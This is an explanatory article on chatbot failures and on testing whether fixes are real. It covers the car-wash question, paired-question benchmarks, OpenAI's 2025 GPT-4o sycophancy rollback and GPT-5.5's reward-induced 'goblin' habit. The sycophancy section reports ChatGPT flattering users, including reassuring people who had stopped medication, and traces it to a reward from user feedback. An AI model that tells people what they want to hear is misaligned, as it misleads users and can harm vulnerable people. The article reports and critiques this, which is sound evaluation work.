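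Still, the answers to all seven questions Smith lists improved overnight, which would rarely happen by chance unless good answers were already common. Gelman suggested that OpenAI might have updated the model without announcing it, or that the program's many settings were responsible. Either would explain why several answers changed at once without anyone correcting them by hand. The reworded question is weak evidence against these explanations, because Smith reports only one reply to it. For stronger evidence, he would have needed to ask both versions many times on both days.

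Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two critics of GPT-3, ran a larger retest in June 2022. According to *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they gave the then-current version of the model 80 of their earlier examples and found some improvement since 2020. The examples had been public for two years, so the improvement could reflect better reasoning or training data contamination.

### A riddle with one fact changed

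In a well-known riddle, a man dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Suppose someone rewrites the riddle to say that the boy was alone in the car and that the surgeon is his father, then asks how the surgeon is related to the boy. A model that has memorised the original solution may still answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, because the new text closely resembles the many copies of the original in its training data.

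A developer could train the model to answer "father" to this version. But this narrow fix might teach the model to say "father" whenever a riddle involved a surgeon and an injured boy, and it would then fail on the original. Anthropic's instruction to Claude 3.7 to quote every premise before solving a classic puzzle addressed the cause more directly. It made the model write out the changed fact just before answering, when that fact was most likely to affect the answer.

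The car wash question was new when it spread, so no model could have memorised a wrong answer to it. Models got it wrong because they tend to recommend walking when the distance is short, which is usually sensible.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post soon reached the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments.

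Within days, Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and tools for improving their answers, put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 models answered correctly the first time. Opper then asked each model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right.

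Opper has a commercial interest in such results, and Wunderlich recommends the kind of product it sells as a way to prevent similar mistakes. However, the company published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

Some of the correct answers in the single run were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" the first time and "walk" in all ten later runs, with nearly the same reasoning. The reasoning was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution, which Sonar first gave as a reason to drive and later treated as compatible with walking. Other models' answers acknowledged the problem but were still wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

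In its "at long last" post on 28 April, OpenAI presented the car wash question and "strawberry" as solved. That day ChatGPT gave 9to5Google the right answer, but it still recommended walking when TechRadar tried the question with GPT-5.5. The two outlets seem to have worded the question slightly differently, and neither reports how many times it asked. If OpenAI had stored a reply to this question, as some users suspected, that reply did not work reliably even on the day of the announcement.

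TechRadar also tried three competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended walking, while Gemini and Grok pointed out that the car had to come too. Grok added that the question had become "a popular test" of whether a person or an AI grasps the goal. The question had evidently appeared in Grok's training data or in a search, so its correct answer is poor evidence of how it would handle a similar problem that nobody had written about.

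### Measuring whether the car matters to the answer

Even a model that has never seen the question can correctly answer "drive" without taking into account that the car must be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model may simply default to driving as the safe choice. A tester can check for this by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that defaults to driving will still answer "drive", while one that accounts for whether the car is needed should answer "walk".

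Li and colleagues call the difference between a model's answers to the two questions its selectivity, S:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is the rate at which the model chooses "drive" when the car is needed, and pR is the rate when it is not. A model that always gets both questions right has an S of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chooses "drive" gets a perfect score on the viral question, but its S is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a model that always chooses "walk". The formula also works for other choices if "drive" is replaced by the option that the unstated requirement calls for. Across all the situations that Li's team tested, GPT-5.4 had an S of 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

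The usual test includes only questions where the requirement applies, so it measures pA and ignores pR. A fairer score is the model's average accuracy on both kinds of question, ½(pA + 1 − pR). pA exceeds this average by ½(pR − (1 − pA)), where pR is how often the model applies a requirement that isn't there and 1 − pA is how often it misses one that is. The usual test therefore overstates a model's accuracy whenever the first error is more common. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time when the requirement applied and 69% of the time when it did not, an average of about 80%, so testing only the first kind of question would have overstated its accuracy by 11 percentage points.

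To measure S properly, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differ by a very small edit. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the team kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed that action. The final test, CORE-100, contains 100 of the 141 candidate pairs. The team's pair about the car wash and the gift card seems to have been rejected, since its code number is on their list of exclusions. The test should therefore depend less on whether a model has memorised the viral question, although the researchers warn that publicity about it could still have raised some scores.

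In July 2026, ten models each received every version seven times. The table shows the results, with a separate column for the 16 pairs most like the car wash question. In these pairs, too, something has to be physically present at the destination.

| Model | Chose the required option when it was needed (pA) | Chose it when it was not needed (pR) | Selectivity (S) | pA on the 16 pairs like the car wash |
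|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
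| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |

Every model applied requirements that weren't there more often than it missed real ones. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.6, which got every question right when the requirement applied, including all those like the car wash question, but chose the more cautious option in 18% of cases where there was no longer any reason to. It would have ranked first on a test made up only of questions like the viral one, but it ranks fourth on S.

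Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, by less than the margin of error. The raters' score of 0.867 somewhat overstates how well people in general would score, because the team used the same ratings to choose the pairs.

The models missed real requirements mainly on the pairs like the car wash question. Across all ten models, 73% of answers to those pairs were right, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 chose the right option in 47% of its answers to the 16 pairs, slightly below chance. This shows that an OpenAI model still in use that summer had the general problem. It doesn't directly test OpenAI's April announcement, because GPT-5.4 is older than the model TechRadar used and Li's team reached it through the API,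 without ChatGPT's system prompt.

### How distance outweighs the car

Li and colleagues also looked more closely at why models answer "walk". For seven openly available models, they calculated how much more likely each was to answer "walk" than "drive" when it could not write any reasoning first. A score above zero meant "walk" was more likely. They then moved the car wash further away in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

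In all seven models, the score for the car wash fell as the distance grew, much as the score for the coffee shop did, but from a lower starting point. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. It began to favour driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. If a model had treated the car as essential, its score for the car wash would have stayed below zero at about the same level at every distance. Instead, the models treated wanting to wash the car as one more reason to drive, which a short distance could outweigh.

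GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, so it would have passed the viral test. But distance still affected its car wash score much as it did in the other models. It favoured driving because its preference for walking was very weak to begin with, scoring only 0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away. The goal of washing the car lowered its score about as much as it did for several of the models that failed, but because GPT-OSS-120B started so low, this took it below zero, the range that favours driving.

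The same model said "drive" only once in ten tries in Opper's test, where it had to give reasons. The way a tester collects the answer can evidently change the results for a single question a great deal. Li's method also measures a model's immediate preference, which may differ from what it would conclude after reasoning. The detailed measurements cover only the car wash, a petrol station and a tyre shop, though tests that varied a price or the distance to carry something heavy gave similar patterns.

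### Prompts that appear to fix the answer

A developer can try to correct the car wash answer quickly by adding instructions to the system prompt. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher who works on the interview-coaching program InterviewMate, tested several such additions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the question 20 times with each. Jo's version of the question put the car wash 100 metres away instead of 50.

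With no system prompt, Claude never said "drive". Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Giving it facts about the user, including that her car was parked in her driveway, produced 6 correct answers out of 20. The most effective single addition was an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before recommending anything. This method, known as STAR, is one that job applicants use to structure interview answers. It produced 17 correct answers, and combining it with the facts about the user and some further background produced 20.

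Stating the task seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash or something similar. In the three wrong ones, it described a task for the person. Jo's explanation is that Claude already had the information it needed, and that writing down the goal put the car in the text it was continuing. The follow-up questions support this. When Claude had recommended walking without any system prompt, Jo asked how the car would get washed, and Claude corrected itself 95% of the time. But the question was leading, so the result shows only that Claude could recognise the mistake after a strong hint.

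The instruction worked far less well inside a longer prompt. In March, Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction on its own, in a prompt of about ten lines, Claude answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With InterviewMate's real system prompt, which contained the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions, Claude answered correctly in none of 20 tries for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

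Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged Claude to answer before working through the steps. In one reply, Claude began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. This fits Jo's explanation well, but it is a single example from a separate manual test. Jo did not remove the suspect instructions one at a time, so the length of the prompt or the position of the four steps within it could also be responsible.

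While investigating, Jo found a real case of a stored answer being given to the wrong question. InterviewMate keeps prepared answers to common interview questions and can return one without consulting the model. Because of a programming error, it treated "should i walk or drive" as nearly identical to "tell me about yourself", which has the same number of characters, and returned a prepared answer. A company that hard-codes a reply to a viral prompt has to make the matching rule loose enough to catch small rewordings but strict enough to exclude unrelated questions.

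A larger weakness of Jo's two studies is that "drive" was always the right answer. Jo never asked about a trip where walking was better, so the prompt that worked 100 times out of 100 might have made Claude take the car into account, or it might have made Claude recommend driving for any trip. The March study also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so it is unclear how many of those 100 correct answers were due to the prompt. TechRadar got a wrong answer from the same model, which suggests that the prompt helped, but that was one attempt in the Claude app.

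Li and colleagues tested three prompts on each of four models, using both versions of their 100 pairs. They asked the models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed an improvement in S that was unlikely to be chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. Breaking down the goal raised S by 0.041 for DeepSeek R1, which was already among the best models.

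Listing conditions shows how a prompt can look like a fix. On an earlier set of 500 questions, most of which were not closely matched pairs, it raised the share of questions GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the 100 careful pairs, it barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy where the requirement applied, but the model acted on a requirement that wasn't there about five percentage points more often. S therefore fell by 0.044. The two sets differ in format, scoring and how closely their questions match, so Li's team could not say which difference explains the conflicting results.

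A fourth prompt did much more damage. It told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to consider whether its answer would still achieve the goal. DeepSeek R1 remained just as accurate when the requirement applied, but it became far more likely to act on a requirement when there was none, and its S fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A developer who tested this prompt only on questions like the viral one would have missed the problem.

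An automatic grader can make the same mistake as the model it is grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark a sample of answers and told it which hidden requirement each pair was about. It graded correctly when the requirement applied, but when the requirement did not apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the team gave it only the question, the right answer and the model's response, it made no errors.

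### Requests that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash*, published by Wu, Xue and colleagues in July 2026, presents a harder test of the same weakness. Its 1,145 questions are requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The questions include many numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, a model must point out that the plan cannot work, without going on to supply one.

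The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5, the model that gave TechRadar the wrong answer in April, passed 45.5%, and eight of the 12 passed less than 30%. These rates don't show how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because Wu's team used AI models to write and rewrite the questions and selected versions that a strong model failed.

In many failures, the model noticed that the plan was impossible but went along with it anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 44% of cases, more often than it passed. Wu and colleagues retested four of the models on such cases. When they told a model what was wrong with the plan, or asked about the relevant fact without the story, it answered satisfactorily more than 90% of the time. This agrees with Jo's finding that Claude could usually correct itself. The models mostly had the relevant knowledge, but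 the way the question was put kept them from using it.

Wu and colleagues also report that short additions to the prompt helped considerably. The best one told the model to check first whether the task was possible. But every question in their test contained an impossible plan, so a model that rejected more plans, whether or not they worked, would also have scored higher. The test needed similar plans that do work, such as carrying water in an ordinary spoon, to show whether the instruction helped models tell the two apart. The results Li's team got with DeepSeek R1 are a good reason to test this.

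Nobody seems to have published a paired test of models released since July 2026, so it is unknown whether the newest ones still overlook that the car has to be at the car wash, or now recommend driving too readily.

### Is it a trick question?

A common objection to the car wash question is that people would fail it too. The question is misleading, because asking whether to walk or drive implies that both are possible. A cooperative listener might suppose that the car is already at the car wash or that the person only wants to look at the prices. Mentioning 50 metres also suggests that the answer depends on the distance.

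Opper had the data company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, with the same two options and no further context, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected a much higher figure. The result partly supports the objection, since more than a quarter of people made the same mistake as the chatbots, but only seven of the 53 models had a higher success rate. The people also had little reason to think for long before pressing a button, whereas a developer can make a chatbot spend longer on its answer.

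Li's trained, paid human raters chose the required option in 96% of cases. This is not a fair comparison with Rapidata's crowd, because Li's team discarded scenarios on which its raters disagreed. But that selection also weakens the objection for the 100 remaining pairs, since careful readers nearly always agreed on what to do.

The objection is also weak against the opposite error, choosing the unnecessary option after the unstated requirement has been removed. The question then contains no trap, because the obvious answer is correct. The models chose the unnecessary option in 12% to 39% of their answers, compared with about 10% for the raters.

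## Failures whose causes OpenAI published: flattery and goblins

OpenAI does not seem to have said what it changed, if anything, before announcing that ChatGPT could handle the "strawberry" and car wash questions. It was much more open about two other failures, publishing two posts in 2025 about an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and explaining in 2026 why its models kept mentioning goblins. Google had also given causes for Gemini's inaccurate images, but OpenAI went further by naming the training signals it held responsible.

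### The update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon began sharing examples of its absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, ChatGPT also reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

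Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear, even if it is false or bad for them.

OpenAI first responded, before the rollback, by editing the system prompt overnight. Fortune (2025) printed the old and new wording, which a user had extracted. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's tone with one to avoid flattery. The new instruction applied to every subject, but it had to counteract what the model had just learned in training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that such instructions have limits.

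OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, the company said little about the cause beyond admitting that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". He much preferred the second post, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

According to the second post, OpenAI's reinforcement learning scores each answer by combining several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also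 seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report training the same model without the new signal, which would have been the most direct way to confirm the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, report that staff examined the components of the update and reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to the conversations users liked.

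### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on its standard test questions and tried it on a small number of users. Both results looked good, but none of the tests was designed to track sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company later said that decision was wrong.

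According to the newspaper, four employees said that users in the trial were more likely to come back to this version every day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

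Both statements could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. But they suggest different remedies. If nobody had identified the problem, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. But if its staff had identified it and managers released the update anyway, a better test would help only if managers were willing to act on a bad result.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users in a trial liked the model. It also promised to announce subtle updates as well as major ones, and to list their known limitations. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, an online essay, objects that OpenAI was still testing only for failures it had already named.

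### What the rollback restored

A rollback corrects variants of a failure very well because it removes everything the update added, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The company also already has experience with the older model. But a rollback brings back all of that model's faults.

OpenAI described the restored model as "more balanced" and did not say which version it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as an update from late March, known inside the company as GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says instead that OpenAI restored the version from November 2024. The newspaper's account is probably right, because it is more detailed and draws on interviews with staff. If so, OpenAI restored one of the updates that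 Sam Altman, its chief executive, had criticised when he wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a figure for how much the flattery fell. After the rollback, a CNN journalist asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity (CNN, 2025). The question was extreme, and a model that answers it sensibly can still praise a bad business plan.

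The wider problem seems to have continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people throughout the spring and summer. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The report does not identify which version each person was using, or prove that flattery caused the crises. The rollback ended the public embarrassment within days, but the restored model remained ChatGPT's default until August.

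### Sycophancy in later models

The replacement, GPT-5, agreed with users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who cite two outside evaluations. In October 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both evaluations measured how the model treats people in distress, which overlaps with sycophancy but is not the same, because a model can recognise a crisis and still overpraise an essay.

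Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT more agreeable. It had also counted daily return visits in favour of the April update.

Anthropic measured sycophancy more directly in 2026, in a study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Willison quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, so the figures aren't Claude's usual rate. They also depend on what people asked and what Anthropic counted as sycophantic. Relationship advice is particularly hard to judge because Claude normally hears only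 one side of the story. The figures show that sycophancy was still common in some kinds of conversation a year after OpenAI's rollback, though they can't be used to compare Claude with ChatGPT.

### The instruction about goblins

By 28 April 2026, the day OpenAI announced its success with "strawberry", people were sharing an odd line from the instructions for Codex, the company's coding tool. The line barred GPT-5.5, released the week before, from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* explains that the line was in a document OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone could read it there, but OpenAI had not drawn attention to it.

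Users already had examples of the habit. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about* (2026), a reposted press report, mentions camera advice for anyone who wanted "filthy neon sparkle goblin mode". In another case, GPT-5.5 said it would keep watching a task to avoid leaving "a little perf gremlin running unattended", meaning a small performance problem. An OpenAI engineer replied to that user, "I thought we fixed this sorry."

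The instruction was better designed than a word filter. It covered creatures that nobody had listed, and its exception for relevant mentions let Codex help someone program a game about goblins. But it applied only in Codex. Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, had no such instruction. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that, in Arena's data, GPT-5.5 used words like "goblin" and "gremlin" more than earlier models did.

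### How one reward spread the habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) followed on 29 April. It says staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since that model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The post does not give the rates themselves, so the words may still have been rare. The company did not find the increase especially alarming.

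OpenAI looked again after a larger rise with GPT-5.4. This time it found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in Nerdy, one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT, an option OpenAI had promised in its first post about flattery. Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

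OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers the model had given to the same task during training, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

The other third of mentions came from outside Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose in those answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the playful answers contained goblins. The model wrote more such answers, and some became examples for later training. A model trained on those examples would then mention goblins without being rewarded for it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in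 the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5.

This account is convincing because it explains why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. But it is based on correlations. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may not have favoured the word itself. Something else in the training could also have increased mentions both with and without the Nerdy prompt. To rule that out, OpenAI would have had to train a comparable model without the Nerdy reward, and it does not report doing so.

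### Repairing the cause and blocking the word

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so OpenAI added the instruction to suppress them.

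A narrow block is a reasonable stopgap when the general fix has to wait for the next model.

The training filter carries a small risk of removing useful text. Besides goblins and gremlins, OpenAI found that the model overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not explain in its post whether the filter kept ordinary mentions of the listed animals. If it removed them all, later models would have seen fewer examples of people writing about real pigeons, though this probably matters little because they learn from so much other text.

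### What outsiders could check

Arena's data independently confirmed that GPT-5.5 used the words more often. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm why, because the reward signals and training examples are private. Before OpenAI's post, the writer Scott Alexander guessed that training had accidentally rewarded the habit. He suspected the cause was a few human raters who liked goblins, but OpenAI does not mention such raters.

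*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post from outside OpenAI, presents test results as evidence against an accident of training, which is the cause OpenAI then described. The tester put several short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. The questions included requests for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", and topics to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 did not mention goblins in any of its 30 answers. The older GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" as its favourite word eight times out of ten.

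The questions were probably the problem. GPT-5.5 put goblins into metaphors while discussing other things, and a request for a single word leaves no room for a metaphor. The tester had also set the models to reason at length, whereas Arena, according to Techflie, saw the increase most clearly when GPT-5.5 was not in its high-thinking mode. Anyone who used these questions to check a repair would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was already fixed.

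In the same test, the Codex instructions may have had side effects. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the instructions and "good" all ten times with them. When asked to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.4 never chose a goblin without the instructions, but did so three times in ten with them. The Codex prompt contains much more than the line about goblins, so another part of it may have caused these changes.

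OpenAI has made the instruction's effect easy to test. Its post includes a command that starts Codex with the goblin line deleted and the other instructions left in place, so a tester can give both versions the same coding tasks and count the mentions of creatures in the replies. Nobody could make such a comparison for ChatGPT's blocked names or Grok's image restrictions. The test would not measure the effect of the changes to training. That would require counting creature words in ordinary conversations with a model that OpenAI trained after removing the reward and that had no instruction against using them. Arena could do this by extending its chart to newer models, but it does not seem to have published such a count.

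## How to test whether a vanished failure has been fixed

OpenAI let anyone delete its goblin instruction and compare the results. Companies rarely allow this, so a tester usually has only the chatbot's answers as evidence. A chatbot might stop giving a well-known wrong answer for at least six reasons, and careful testing can rule out some of them.

### Why a failure might stop appearing

The failure may never have happened every time. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails 30% of the time will look fixed to about seven in ten people who try it once. Testers can repeat the prompt many times to estimate how often it fails now, but to tell whether that rate has fallen they also need an earlier measurement, which a viral screenshot doesn't provide.

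The user may also be getting a different model, or the same model with more time to reason. Many apps offer several models and reasoning settings, and a model can change under the same name, as GPT-4o did. A tester should try the prompt in every available setting. If the failure returns with reasoning off, the extra reasoning probably explains the correct answer, and the company may have done nothing about this particular failure.

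A chatbot that searches the web may find an article about its own mistake and take the answer from it. The tester can switch search off or check whether the reply contains links. If the app allows neither, the tester can use a variant of the prompt that nobody has written about.

Contamination and a deliberate narrow fix are hard to tell apart, because both correct the viral prompt and leave the variants failing. A fix outside the model is easier to detect. If a company has hard-coded a reply or added a line to its app's system prompt, the same model should still fail in the API. A hard-coded reply would probably also have the same wording every time. If the right answer appears in both the app and the API, the model has probably learned it, and testers can't tell from its answers whether the company deliberately trained it on the question.

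A model's training date can sometimes help show why a failure vanished. The car wash question spread in February 2026, so a model that finished training before then could not have learned the answer from the publicity. If such a model began to answer correctly with the same weights, the cause would have to be in the software around it. For models trained later, outsiders cannot tell whether the model picked up the answer from the publicity or was deliberately trained on it. The difference matters for judging the company's honesty, but users will see the same failures on variants of the question either way.

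If the chatbot has improved generally, it should also do better on variants of the original prompt, including reversed ones. Success on public variants is not conclusive, because the company may have patched those too.

### Running the test

The tester should first save the viral prompt exactly, including capitals and punctuation, because these can change the tokens the model receives. The tester should also record the date, the app or API, the model's name, the reasoning setting, and whether search and memory were on. Li and colleagues, who wrote the paired questions based on the car wash problem, stored the model identifier, settings and time with every response.

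The next step is to repeat the prompt at least 20 times, each time in a new conversation. Within a single conversation, the earlier answers are part of the chatbot's input, and it may copy them.

The tester should write the variants before seeing how the chatbot answers any of them. Anyone who writes them while watching the results will be tempted to keep the ones that support a suspicion. Li's team guarded against this by recording a hash of its questions, a short code calculated from the file, before putting them to any model. Any change to the file would produce a different code, so the team can later prove that nobody altered the questions.

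Li and colleagues also set their analysis plan in advance and logged five changes to it. In one, they lowered the minimum score for how natural a question sounded from 4 to 3 out of 5, because a minimum of 4 would have excluded every question that met the other criteria. They based that change on the human ratings alone. A tester can reasonably correct a bad plan, as long as the chatbot's answers do not influence the correction.

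The test also needs reversed variants and unrelated questions as controls. If the chatbot improves just as much on the controls, the company has probably released a better model rather than a fix for this failure. If it gets worse on them, the fix may have caused damage elsewhere.

Each group of questions needs its own score. When Li and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout to list the conditions for reaching a goal, it answered 57.8% of questions correctly in all ten attempts, up from 51.2%. But on questions with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so the whole gain came from questions without one.

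Often nobody measured the failure properly before it disappeared. If the company still offers an older version of the model, testers can compare it with the new one. API names that include a date, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", should always lead to the same model. Undated names are less reliable. DeepSeek's "deepseek-reasoner" led to its R1 model throughout Li's tests, but the company planned to retire the name, so anyone who repeats the tests later may reach a different model. Testers should compare both versions through the API, because the app adds its own system prompt and filters.

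Finally, the tester should repeat all the tests after some weeks. The original failure may return, as the "strawberry" failure did with GPT-5.2, or the company may extend its fix to the variants.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a chatbot 20 times in March how many r's are in "strawberry" and gets 2 right answers. The tester also asks 20 times about each of ten other words, such as "cranberry", and gets 60 right answers out of 200. In May, people report that the failure has gone. The tester repeats the tests and gets 20 right answers out of 20 for "strawberry" and 64 out of 200 for the other words.

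The success rate has risen by 90 percentage points on the viral prompt (from 10% to 100%) and by 2 points on the variants (from 30% to 32%), a difference of 88 points.

Chance cannot explain the result for "strawberry". If the chatbot had been equally likely to answer correctly in both months, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred million tests. A general improvement in counting is also a poor explanation, because it should have helped with the other words much more than it did. The remaining explanations are a web search, contamination or a narrow fix. Repeating the test with search switched off would check whether a web search was responsible.

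The 200 answers about other words are worth much less than 200 independent tests. Suppose the chatbot always gets three of the ten words right and always gets the other seven wrong. It will give 60 right answers out of 200, but the tester learns nothing by asking about any word more than once. Another ten words might easily have included only one that the chatbot could count, or five. The effective number of independent tests is

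n = 200 / (1 + 19r)

Here 19 is the number of runs per word minus one, and r measures how similar the answers to the same word are. If those answers are no more alike than answers to different words, r is 0 and n is 200. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to a given word, r is 1 and n is only 10. With r at 0.5, n is about 19. The margin of error on the 30% success rate is about 6 points either way with 200 independent tests and about 28 points with ten.

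Real models can give nearly the same results when prompts are repeated. Li and colleagues put 400 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven times each. It answered about 90% of them correctly all seven times, and it got no prompt right exactly five or six times. The team therefore based its margins of error on the number of scenarios, not the number of answers, by redrawing the set of scenarios at random 10,000 times and measuring how much the results varied.

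Testing more words would therefore improve the example much more than repeating each word more often. Asking about 200 words once each would take the same number of queries as asking about ten words 20 times each, and would give far more information about letter counting in general.

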